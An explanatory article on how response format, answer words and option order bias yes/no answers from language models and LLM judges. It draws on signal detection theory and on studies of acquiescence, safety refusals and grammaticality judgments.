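# Label and response-format biases in evaluating language models and in LLM judges

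## What is mixed into a model's yes or no?

Much of what people know about language models comes from asking them short questions with only a few permitted answers. Researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, a sentence is grammatical, or an action is morally acceptable. Developers use models as LLM judges, which read another model's output and accept or reject it. Both groups treat the answer as a measurement of a construct, the property they want to learn about, such as knowledge, moral stance or answer quality. Label and response-format biases are errors in that measurement that occur when the answer depends partly on the form of the question or on the word, letter or position the model must use to answer.

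Suppose a model is asked, "Is this action acceptable? Answer yes or no," and it answers "no". The evaluator records that the model finds the action unacceptable, which may well be right. But the answer also denies the proposition in the question, uses the word "no", and matches the option printed second. A model may produce "no" more readily than "yes" for reasons unrelated to the action. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the verdict, the answer word and the printed position coincide in a single token, so one answer cannot show which of them produced it.

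Small changes to the question can separate some of these factors. If the evaluator asks "Is this action unacceptable?", a model that disapproves of the action must now answer "yes". If the instruction reads "Answer no or yes", the word "no" comes first. A model with a settled view should change its answer word in the first case and keep it in the second. Denial and the word "no" are harder to separate because they always occur together in a yes/no format. A model that tends to reject whatever it is asked and a model that favours the word "no" would give the same answers to both wordings. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs other response labels, such as letters whose meanings can be swapped.

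### From probabilities to a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Suppose "yes" gets 0.48 after our question, "no" gets 0.40, and other openings such as "It" share the remaining 0.12. An evaluator who always takes the more probable answer records "yes" every time. A second evaluator samples at temperature 1, drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and discards anything other than yes or no. This gives "yes" in about 55% of the recorded answers. A third generates no text and computes log(0.48/0.40), about 0.18, where the sign gives the answer and the size gives its strength. A shift of 0.2 towards "no" on that log scale, whatever its source, would change the first evaluator's results from all yes to all no, but the second's by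 only five percentage points.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used the third method to ask open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, averaged over both orders of the two options, and excluded from his main comparisons any condition in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability. The averaging mattered because the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of a set of short chat messages under one order of the options and for none of them under the other. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model's top answer was the same for more than 95% of the texts and so showed little besides its bias toward that answer, even though the underlying probabilities still varied from text to text.

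In a benchmark, the evaluator compares each answer with a key and reports the share correct. This is easy when models comply with the format. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked for one-word answers about legal texts, and 99.4% of roughly 153,000 yes/no replies contained only that word. Value surveys have no key, so Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, compared the distributions of answers across wordings. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, put a letter in front of each option, and drew 50 valid answers per question at temperature 1.

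Safety checks often start from free-text replies. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent safe and unsafe requests to 13 models. An LLM judge, which saw only the reply, sorted each one into one of six categories, such as compliance, refusal or a request for clarification. They counted refusals as positive responses and everything else as negative, so the judge's decisions about what was a refusal became part of each tested model's score. When an LLM judge returns pass or fail directly, the share of passes is the score.

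### Three sources of too many noes

Suppose a model answers "no" to 70 of 100 questions. The simplest explanation is that "no" is the correct answer to 70 of them. Before calling the model biased toward "no", an evaluator needs to know the base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is "no".

Base rates also give an uncertain model a legitimate reason to lean toward one answer, though it can lean too little or too much. If most answers in a set are no and a case is unclear, "no" is the better guess. Laubrock tested this by telling models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Between these two conditions, the log-odds of an AI text rise from ln(0.2/0.8) to ln(0.8/0.2), so an ideal observer's answer should shift by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. Base models shifted by less. Most of the versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into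 an assistant, shifted by more.

The model may also answer no because it does hold a negative view. It may judge most of the actions in a moral survey to be wrong, and without an answer key, an evaluator has no obvious standard for deciding that 70 noes are too many. The best an evaluator can do is ask the same questions in other ways and check whether the answers still express the same view.

A model may also answer No because it favours the word or its position, or because it tends to deny whatever it is asked, and this can look exactly like a negative view. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether using a given tool was a wise choice, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A model biased against recommending action answers No too often, and so does a model biased towards the word No. They therefore also asked whether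 using the tool was a mistake. A model biased against recommending action should answer Yes to that question, while a model biased towards the word should still answer No.

### Equal accuracy, opposite leans

Accuracy alone shows none of this. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are more informative. The hit rate is the share of true "yes" cases the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true "no" cases it answers yes. The figures below are invented and include a third model that always answers no, for comparison.

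| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy when 50% of correct answers are yes | Accuracy when 20% are yes | Accuracy when 80% are yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leans to no | 60% | 10% | 75% | 84% | 66% |
| B, leans to yes | 90% | 40% | 75% | 66% | 84% |
| Always no | 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Models A and B tie on a balanced test, but changing the mix of questions can put either one ahead by 18 points with no change to either model. When 20% of the correct answers are yes, the model that answers without using the question scores higher than B.

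Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, splits the two rates into two quantities. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives the standard picture as applied to language models: each case supplies some amount of evidence, the evidence for true "yes" cases and true "no" cases forms two overlapping distributions, and the respondent answers yes above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the standardised distance between the means of the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the location of the threshold. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the simplest version is

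d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For model A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives d′ = 1.53 and c = +0.51. Model B has the same d′ and a c of −0.51. The two models distinguish the cases equally well, but A is biased toward "no" and B is biased toward "yes" by the same amount.

Real models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model should call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found balanced accuracies (the mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. To improve them, a developer would need to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

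For the same reason, a bias towards one answer sometimes looks like skill. Braun describes a contract-clause task on which Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes only nine times under neutral wording, so wording that produced more noes lowered its accuracy. On another task, Mistral-Small-24B had made 40 such errors, and the extra noes raised its accuracy. Safety scores have the same problem, because a model that refuses more unsafe requests may be discriminating better or may just be refusing more of everything. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced system prompts that stressed answering with ones that stressed refusing, the criterion moved towards refusal in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

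The kind of case in a benchmark affects the criterion, but the proportion of yes and no cases does not, because the evaluator computes hit and false-alarm rates within each class. A benchmark full of "no" cases that almost deserve a yes will make every model look more permissive, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across ordinary benchmarks. They also note that the criterion combines all response preferences, including a preference for one answer word. A c of +0.51 therefore shows that model A leans toward "no", but not whether the cause is caution or a preference for the word "no".

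### Acquiescence in human surveys

Survey researchers found a version of this problem decades before language models existed. They call it acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In a 1999 review, the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick described studies in which people heard no question and had to guess which answer an experimenter was imagining. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". In ten other studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10% and found similar evidence for true/false and yes/no questions. People also answer factual yes/no questions correctly more often when the right answer is yes.

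The reason people do this is less settled. Psychologists have mostly pointed to agreeable personalities, and sociologists to deference towards interviewers of higher status. Krosnick attributes it to satisficing, which means settling for an adequate answer to save effort. He argues that people tend to look first for reasons to agree, and some stop before reaching the reasons to disagree.

The usual advice is to avoid agree/disagree questions and ask about the construct directly, for example "How often do you feel sad?" with answers from "never" to "constantly". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives a reason for this. A respondent to an agree/disagree item must form a judgment and then translate it into agreement or disagreement, and the answer may not show what the judgment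 was. Someone who rejects "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, happy only 55% of the time, or always happy and so object to "generally". A "no" to "Is this action acceptable?" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the action is monstrous or that it is admirable and "acceptable" is too weak a word.

In two Dutch surveys, Saris and colleagues found agree/disagree items less reliable than direct questions, and items containing "not" less reliable still. Adding negated versions of each question to cancel acquiescence therefore introduces new errors. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, found little evidence that switching to direct questions improves data quality. It is much better established that people acquiesce than that direct questions help.

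Models do not necessarily inherit people's tendency to agree. They don't get tired halfway through a questionnaire, though they learned from text by people who do. Braun therefore thought it plausible that models would show some acquiescence, but found a bias towards the word "no" in English. Test questions also need careful wording. Tjuatja and colleagues turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?", and Braun objects that a yes to such a negative question does not always clearly mean agreement.

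### An audit that asks once

Suppose a safety audit uses the question "Is this acceptable?" for each of 200 harmful acts, and a model passes if it answers "no" at least 95% of the time. A model with a strong enough bias towards "no" would pass without distinguishing between the acts. The same model would fail if the question were "Is this unacceptable?" Huang argues more generally that most audits use only one form of each question, so their verdicts may have nothing to do with the model's values.

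Adding 200 harmless acts would expose the crudest cases, because a model that answers "no" to everything would also reject those. But this works only if people agree on which acts are harmless. People do not agree on this for contested moral questions, so the evaluator has to vary the form of the question instead.

The right fix also depends on the cause. A lopsided set of questions needs new questions, and a position effect needs testing with the options in both orders. A negative stance may need retraining, or no change if the developer wanted that stance. An LLM judge that leans uniformly towards "fail" might lower every model's score without changing the ranking. That is tolerable on a leaderboard, but much less so when a pass decides whether a model's output reaches a user.

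## Do language models lean towards yes or towards no?

Many language models lean towards one answer on yes/no questions. Some favour "yes" and others "no", and a single model can switch when the dataset or the wording changes. Braun made the clearest claim of a common direction, reporting a lean towards "no" in English, but his published counts fit better with four of his five models leaning towards "yes".

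### Leading questions in opinion surveys

Tjuatja and colleagues had looked for human-style acquiescence first. They rewrote 176 two-option survey questions as leading yes/no questions ("Wouldn't you agree…?") that suggested the first option. The suggested option was A in the original question and "Yes" was A in the new one, so the letter and position stayed the same and the researchers could count how many answers moved to A.

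In six of the nine models, answers moved significantly towards agreement, by 2 to 19 points. Llama 2 13B moved 12 points the other way, and two chat versions of Llama 2 showed no significant change. Most of the models therefore moved in the human direction on acquiescence, although the paper's overall conclusion, which covers five kinds of bias, is that models generally fail to show human response biases.

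This is still weak evidence for a lean towards yes. The rewritten questions always used leading words to promote the first option, never the second. Typos made by scrambling the middle letters of words also shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by more than 20 points, compared with about 6 for the leading question. The models, variants of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

### Braun's lean towards no

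Braun wanted plainer wording and far more data, so he used nine tasks on legal texts. Seven were in English, from the LegalBench benchmark, and asked, for example, whether a sentence defines a term, evidence is hearsay, or a clause caps liability. The other two were a German task on void clauses in consumer contracts and a Polish task on abusive clauses. Five models answered every question: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, gemma-2-27b, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

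Each question came in five phrasings, which makes 37,975 question variations by Braun's main count (his results table adds up to 38,010). For the task about definitions they were:

- Neutral: "What type of sentence is this?", to be answered "Definition" or "Other"
- Yes/no: "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- Negated agreement: the same question with "Don't you agree"
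- Disagreement: the same question with "Do you disagree"

Braun calls the first neutral answer (here "Definition") option A and the other option B. Answering "yes" to the yes/no or agreement question is equivalent to choosing A. When the question is "Do you disagree", "no" is equivalent to A instead. Braun acknowledges that the negated form is ambiguous.

The agreement question produced fewer A-equivalent answers than the neutral one, whereas it should have produced more if models acquiesced as people do. In English, the plain yes/no form drew 31% to 203% more "no" answers than the neutral form drew Bs, and the agreement form drew 29% to 187% more. The disagreement form also increased "no" answers in four of the five models, by 6% for Mistral up to 292% for Gemma, but reduced them by 83% in Llama-3.3-70B. Since "no" rejects option A in the agreement form and accepts it in the disagreement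 form, Braun concluded that the models are biased towards answering "no", whatever it implies.

He found no such pattern in the other two languages. In German, the agreement question increased Mistral's "no" answers by 268% and reduced Gemma's by 57%.

### Recounting the English answers

An evaluator can test for a lean without using the neutral question at all. Take a respondent who has a view on whether a sentence is a definition and no preference between yes and no. This respondent will say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". Over all such pairs, half the answers will be yes, regardless of how many sentences really are definitions and how strictly the respondent judges them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way under pressure, uses the same logic for moral and arithmetic questions. Applied to Braun's pair, its measure of yes/no bias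 is

β = P(yes | "Do you agree?") + P(yes | "Do you disagree?") − 1

β is positive when a model leans towards yes and negative when it leans towards no. The table gives the shares for Braun's 3,394 English questions. The last column, which the paper does not report, is recalculated from his published counts.

| Model | Option A, neutral form | Yes, plain question | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Yes, last two forms together |
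|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| gemma-2-27b | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Llama-3.1-8B answered yes 2,279 times to the agreement question and 2,004 times to the disagreement question. In total, 4,283 of its 6,788 answers (63%) were yes, which gives a β of +0.26. GPT-4o shows almost no lean, and the other four lean towards yes.

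Braun found the opposite bias, towards no, because he compared each count of noes with the number of times the model chose option B in the neutral form. That form always listed A first, and most models chose A far too often. A was correct for 49.5% of the English questions, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it for 86%. In a task about clauses that stop a party from soliciting customers, all five models chose A for all 84 clauses, and half of those answers were wrong. With so few Bs as the baseline, almost any yes/no wording would seem to produce many more noes.

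The result for the disagreement question depends heavily on this baseline. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times. Braun compares this with the 479 times the model chose B under the neutral form, which gives a rise of 190%. But "no" to this question means A, which the model chose 2,915 times under the neutral form. Compared with A, the count fell by 52%, and the same comparison shows a fall in all five models.

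In Braun's comparison, "No" and option B were both printed second, so the rise means that "No" was a more popular second option than words such as "Other" or "Uncapped". It does not mean that "No" was more popular than "Yes". Because Braun never reversed the order, the data also cannot explain the excess of As, which might come from A's position or from A usually naming a specific category.

The recount depends on yes and no being labelled correctly in the table for the disagreement question, and results in the appendix suggest that they are. In a task about keeping an agreement confidential, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" for all 41 clauses that lack the provision and for only 7 of the 41 that contain it, which is roughly how a model that understood the question would answer. If the labels were swapped, the model would have been wrong on every clause that lacks the provision, which is implausible.

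A more serious worry is that the task about definitions, where the lean towards yes is strongest, makes up 39% of the English questions. For the 691 real definitions, Llama-3.3-70B said yes 661 times when asked if it agreed that they were definitions and 681 times when asked if it disagreed, so it must have said yes to both questions for at least 651. Without this task, the yes shares drop to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, 54% for Mistral, 56% for Gemma, 57% for Llama-3.3-70B and 49% for GPT-4o. The four open models still lean towards yes, but the lean is modest and varies by task. On hearsay, Mistral said yes to only about a third of the paired questions.

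The same sum gives 43% to 67% yes in German, depending on the model. In Polish, all five models are above half, at 53% to 81%, although the Polish question uses a verb closer to "deny" than to "disagree".

None of this shows whether the models prefer a token or tend to agree. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, objects that Braun's design cannot separate the two because it runs in only one direction. The recount has the same limit.

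### Balanced questions about the world

Question sets with equal numbers of yes and no answers avoid the trouble with baselines. In 2025, Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, built two such sets and ran them on 16 open-weight models from four families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. One set tests general knowledge, with questions such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. The other supplies a sentence of context, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asks whether Chao is helping, or hindering, Yan. Their measure is simple:

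Bias = (number of yes answers − number of no answers) / number of questions

It runs from −1, for a model that always answers no, to +1, for one that always answers yes.

Without an instruction or examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards yes on general knowledge, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards no on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed MPT's slight lean towards yes on general knowledge to a lean towards no, and changed Falcon's lean from yes to no on the questions with context. Models in the same family leaned the same way for any given dataset and prompt.

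Instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests, were on average 0.04 to 0.17 less biased on this scale than the base models. The worked examples also reduced the lean in every family except MPT.

Bhatt and Ivanova wanted to know why people tend to say yes. The cause may be social pressure, or it may be that people have heard "yes" more often than "no". Models learn from text and face no such pressure, so a steady lean towards yes in models would have favoured the second explanation. They found no such lean and conclude that the human habit is mainly social. The reversals are evidence against a fixed preference copied from word frequencies, but they are weaker evidence about people, since the text a model learns from is a poor substitute for the conversations a child hears.

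In their next study, *RBCorr*, the same researchers did find a common direction, a "moderate" bias towards "No" across all the models before correction (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026). They tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on four balanced yes/no sets. Two were versions of the earlier sets, and the others covered arithmetic and reading comprehension.

The reported result comes from prompts with two worked examples. In all four sets, the first example had the answer No and the second Yes. Copying the latest answer would produce a lean towards yes, so it cannot explain the lean towards no. But continuing the alternation would produce a no, and the reported comparison does not rule out this explanation, because it does not reverse the order of the examples.

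The size of the lean varied a great deal. Bhatt and Ivanova measured it as the distance between the model's share of yes answers and 50%, the share in the answer key. For the base version of Llama3.1-8B, it was 0.19 on general knowledge and 0.41 on reading comprehension, where the model gave the same answer about 91% of the time. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 0.04 and 0.13.

A lean this large limits accuracy. If half the correct answers are yes and a model says yes only 9% of the time, it can get at most 9% + 50% = 59% of the questions right. The base model scored 59.0% on reading comprehension, so nearly all of its rarer answers must have been correct. It could therefore tell many of the yes and no cases apart, which isn't apparent from its score alone.

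### A logic test with 29 models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports the widest spread of leanings towards yes or no. Probability operators are words such as "might", "probably" and "must". A typical item states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The conclusion follows in some of the benchmark's 14,320 prompts but not in others, and some prompts negate the question ("Is it false that…?").

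Hasan and colleagues calculate bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. By their figures, 15 of the 29 models lean towards yes and 14 towards no. Qwen3 0.6B leans most towards yes (+0.84), and the smallest Gemma 4 model leans most towards no (−0.66). On unnegated questions, Qwen3 0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 3% of the time when it was no.

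Models from the same family had similar biases in Bhatt and Ivanova's first study, but not in this one. From the smallest to the largest Qwen 3 model, the biases were +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. The size of the bias tends to shrink as the models grow, but its direction changes three times. The third model had to answer in a constrained format, which might have affected its result. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model was more biased than the smallest.

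Whether models lean towards yes or no also depends on the type of inference. For the inference from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards yes. For the invalid inference that two events will probably both happen because each is probable, 13 leaned towards yes and 16 towards no.

Only nine models beat chance on both kinds of question, and seven of those nine lean towards no. This suggests that more capable models prefer "no", though part of the lean may come from the answer key. The key counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that…?" whenever the conclusion does not follow from the premise, but such a conclusion can still be true. For example, "Savir might be at the party" leaves open whether he probably will be, so a careful reader could answer "no" both when asked if the stronger claim is true and when asked if it is false. Those answers would count as a lean towards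 no.

Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, fits this explanation. On unnegated questions it was right about 98% of the time whether the correct answer was yes or no, so it showed no lean there. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on questions that asked whether it is valid, or whether it is invalid, to conclude something, a wording that avoids the problem. Its overall bias of −0.20 therefore comes from the other negated questions. Some of these are ambiguous for a further reason, since "Does it not follow…?" can invite agreement. The small models' extreme leans appear in the unnegated questions, so they don't need this explanation.

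Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it and read only the first answer token. Their results therefore describe immediate answers, and the same models might lean less towards yes or no if they could reason first.

### How wording shifts the balance

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a multilingual study of judgments about stories, found that answers to plain questions leaned towards no for every combination of model and language, though by varying amounts. Huang, however, found that the type of response bias in moral dilemmas varied between models.

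Parikh found that wording alone can change how often models say yes. He asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, with a separate yes-or-no question for each option. A model that always preferred one option and had no lean towards yes or no would say yes half the time. On average, the models said yes 48% of the time when the question mentioned only one option ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 31% when it listed both options first, and 71% when it was worded "Should I go with Luna?"

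These are not quite the same question. A model may reasonably deny that either name is better and still approve of both as good enough. Parikh also points out that a forced "no" can be a refusal to choose. So neither 31% nor 71% measures only a preference for a word. An evaluator who used just one of these wordings could easily mistake its effect for a trait of the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, said yes to 24% of the questions in the first wording, 2% in the second and 59% in the third.

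## Can models tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, or do they just say yes?

The answer has depended on how researchers asked. In 2023 one team asked three models whether sentences were grammatical, and concluded that the models did little better than chance and were biased towards "yes". A second team tested the same sentences in other ways and concluded that models judge grammar much as people do. Both studies included two of the same models, so much of the disagreement comes from response format and from different views of what counts as knowing grammar.

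### Eighty sentences, ten times each

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, or davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. It used 80 English sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight grammatical phenomena. These included plural attraction, the error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and centre embedding, where one relative clause sits inside another and even correct sentences are hard to read.

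Each prompt consisted of the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and one sentence. The researchers presented every sentence ten times in random order, which gave 800 answers per model.

Overall, the models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. Half the sentences were grammatical, so each model's hit rate (the share of grammatical sentences accepted) and false-alarm rate (the share of ungrammatical sentences accepted) follow from its accuracy and its share of yes answers. The last four columns below are calculated this way from the published figures.

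| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

All three models had low sensitivity, but some leaned towards yes much more than others. This bias doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. ChatGPT answered yes 75% of the time and could still have got 75% of its answers right, but it got only 57% right.

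The models also contradicted their previous answer to the same sentence on roughly a fifth of repeats. Dentella and colleagues had left the models on their default settings, so some of this may be sampling noise. When they kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the yes share rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, so the noise had masked part of the models' lean toward yes.

Eighty native speakers, ten per phenomenon, judged the same sentences. They were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers changed less. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to the violations. However, the people had pressed C for "correct" or N for "not correct" rather than answering in their own words.

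### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected to the question itself in their reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. Asking a model to comment on language, known as metalinguistic prompting, tests both whether it has learned the grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. A person can speak a language fluently without being able to state its rules.

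They therefore used a different readout, or way of eliciting and scoring an answer. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, forming a minimal pair. They then computed the probability the model gave to each whole sentence and counted the model as right if the grammatical one was more probable. The model isn't asked a question, so a preference for the word "yes" cannot affect the result.

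By this measure the models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where the human participants had also done badly (47.1% correct). The same models had scored 59.0% and 55.6% when asked for their judgements.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people sentence by sentence. They took each sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability), subtracted its partner's, and correlated the difference with the share of people who accepted the sentence. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, so people tended to accept sentences that had lower surprisal than their partners. This is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation pools grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model that merely got most pairs right would produce a sizeable negative correlation without tracking any finer differences in what people accept.

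The answer key was also a problem. Some participants accepted every anaphora sentence, including those that Dentella and colleagues had marked wrong for using "themselves" as a singular pronoun, as many speakers do. And 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work". Some of the models' supposedly excessive yeses may therefore have been defensible.

### The rerun with C and N

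Hu and colleagues also repeated the prompting test using the human participants' instruction to respond with C if the sentence is correct and N if it is not. They tested davinci2, davinci3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the yes bias disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the human participants, even when scored with the original answer key, while davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance.

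The result for davinci3 is the most useful because this model had the strongest bias toward "yes" in the first study. With the new instruction, it lost this bias but still could not tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Its 89% yes share therefore depended on the format, and its poor accuracy had some other cause.

The rerun changed at least two parts of the format, so it cannot show which one was responsible. It replaced yes and no with C and N, and it allowed only those two answers instead of a free reply. An instruction to answer "Yes" if the sentence is correct and "No" if it is not would have restricted the reply without changing the words. C and N are also not neutral labels, because they are the initials of "correct" and "not correct", and the test never swapped their meanings.

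The original team responded in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) and at greater length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They doubted that pressing a key had helped the human participants, and predicted that people would give the same judgments if they had to type them. They also found raw replies that ignored the instruction. Hu and colleagues had counted one of these as correct, a sentence about meeting John and Karen that happened to end in "C". If such replies count as errors, people are again more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3.

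Withholding credit for a stray C is reasonable, but scoring it as a wrong judgment makes the result depend on the response format again, because failing to follow an instruction about letters is not evidence of whether a model knows the grammar. This scoring choice matters little here because both teams agree that these two models did poorly when prompted. Leivada and colleagues also accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, but note that the test sentences were online by then and the models may have seen them.

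The exchange shows that a high share of yes answers under one prompt is poor evidence of how a model judges grammar, but not why davinci2 and davinci3 failed under both prompts. They may not have understood the task, or they may have lacked knowledge of grammar. The second explanation is plausible only if the results from sentence pairs do not count as such knowledge.

### Does probability measure grammaticality?

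Leivada and colleagues argue that those results don't count because people judged one sentence at a time, while the models had the easier task of ranking two nearly identical ones. If probability reflected grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as the models' prompted answers. For 13 open models, on these sentences and on a much larger set called BLiMP, the best cut-offs reached 55% to 61%. A model might also give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair only because such word sequences are more common in its training text.

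In January 2026, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cut-off should fail even for a model that has learned the grammar. They treat each sentence as an attempt to express a message m. With a small probability ε the writer makes an error, and K different errors are possible at each step. For a minimal pair, their model comes down to roughly this:

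log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log(1 − ε)

log P(ungrammatical partner) ≈ log P(m) + log(1 − ε) − log(K/ε)

The message is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other leaves only log(K/ε), which is how much the error lowers the log probability. Unrelated sentences have different messages, which don't cancel. If ε is 1% and K is 20, an error makes a sentence 2,000 times less probable, but an ungrammatical sentence whose message is 10,000 times more common will still be more probable than the grammatical one. For instance, GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

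The researchers tested their predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. In random pairings of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even with the best of several formulas that adjust for length or word frequency. Chance is 50% on both measures, so using the original pairs helped less than the descriptions "near-ceiling" and "poor separation" suggest.

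This answers the argument from cut-offs, because a model could fail that test whether or not it knows the grammar. But it does not show that models can judge a sentence on its own, as people do. Comparing pairs of sentences is enough to find out whether a model has learned a grammatical contrast, but a grammar checker has to judge single sentences.

Two later studies tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. They trained it on ordinary English sentences and scrambled versions of them. On unpaired sentences, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical better than the probability the model assigned to each sentence. With Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe ranked a random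 grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability.

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that probability would mislead them. Average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in any of 25 models. This is good evidence that models register more than how common a sentence is. But the probes learned the distinction from the researchers' labels, and a model may hold this information without using it when asked whether a sentence is acceptable.

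### Do models report what they know?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to them, on a larger scale. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs. For each pair, they recorded the difference in log probability between the two sentences and the model's answers to eight metalinguistic prompts. Some prompts showed both sentences and asked which was better, while others asked about one sentence at a time. The answer was always "1" or "2".

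A model might simply prefer "1", so the researchers also ran each prompt with the answers reversed. Suppose that sentence S is option 1 in prompt p₁ and option 2 in prompt p₂. They measured the model's preference for S as

½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

If the model favours "1" by the same amount in both prompts, that amount raises the first bracket and lowers the second, so it cancels out. They treated the single-sentence prompts the same way, with "1" meaning acceptable in one version and unacceptable in the other. They then subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's result from the grammatical one's, which also removes any constant tendency to accept.

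With these controls, every model beat chance under both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked to judge the sentences. This fits the complaint that answering the question is an additional task, which small models struggle with.

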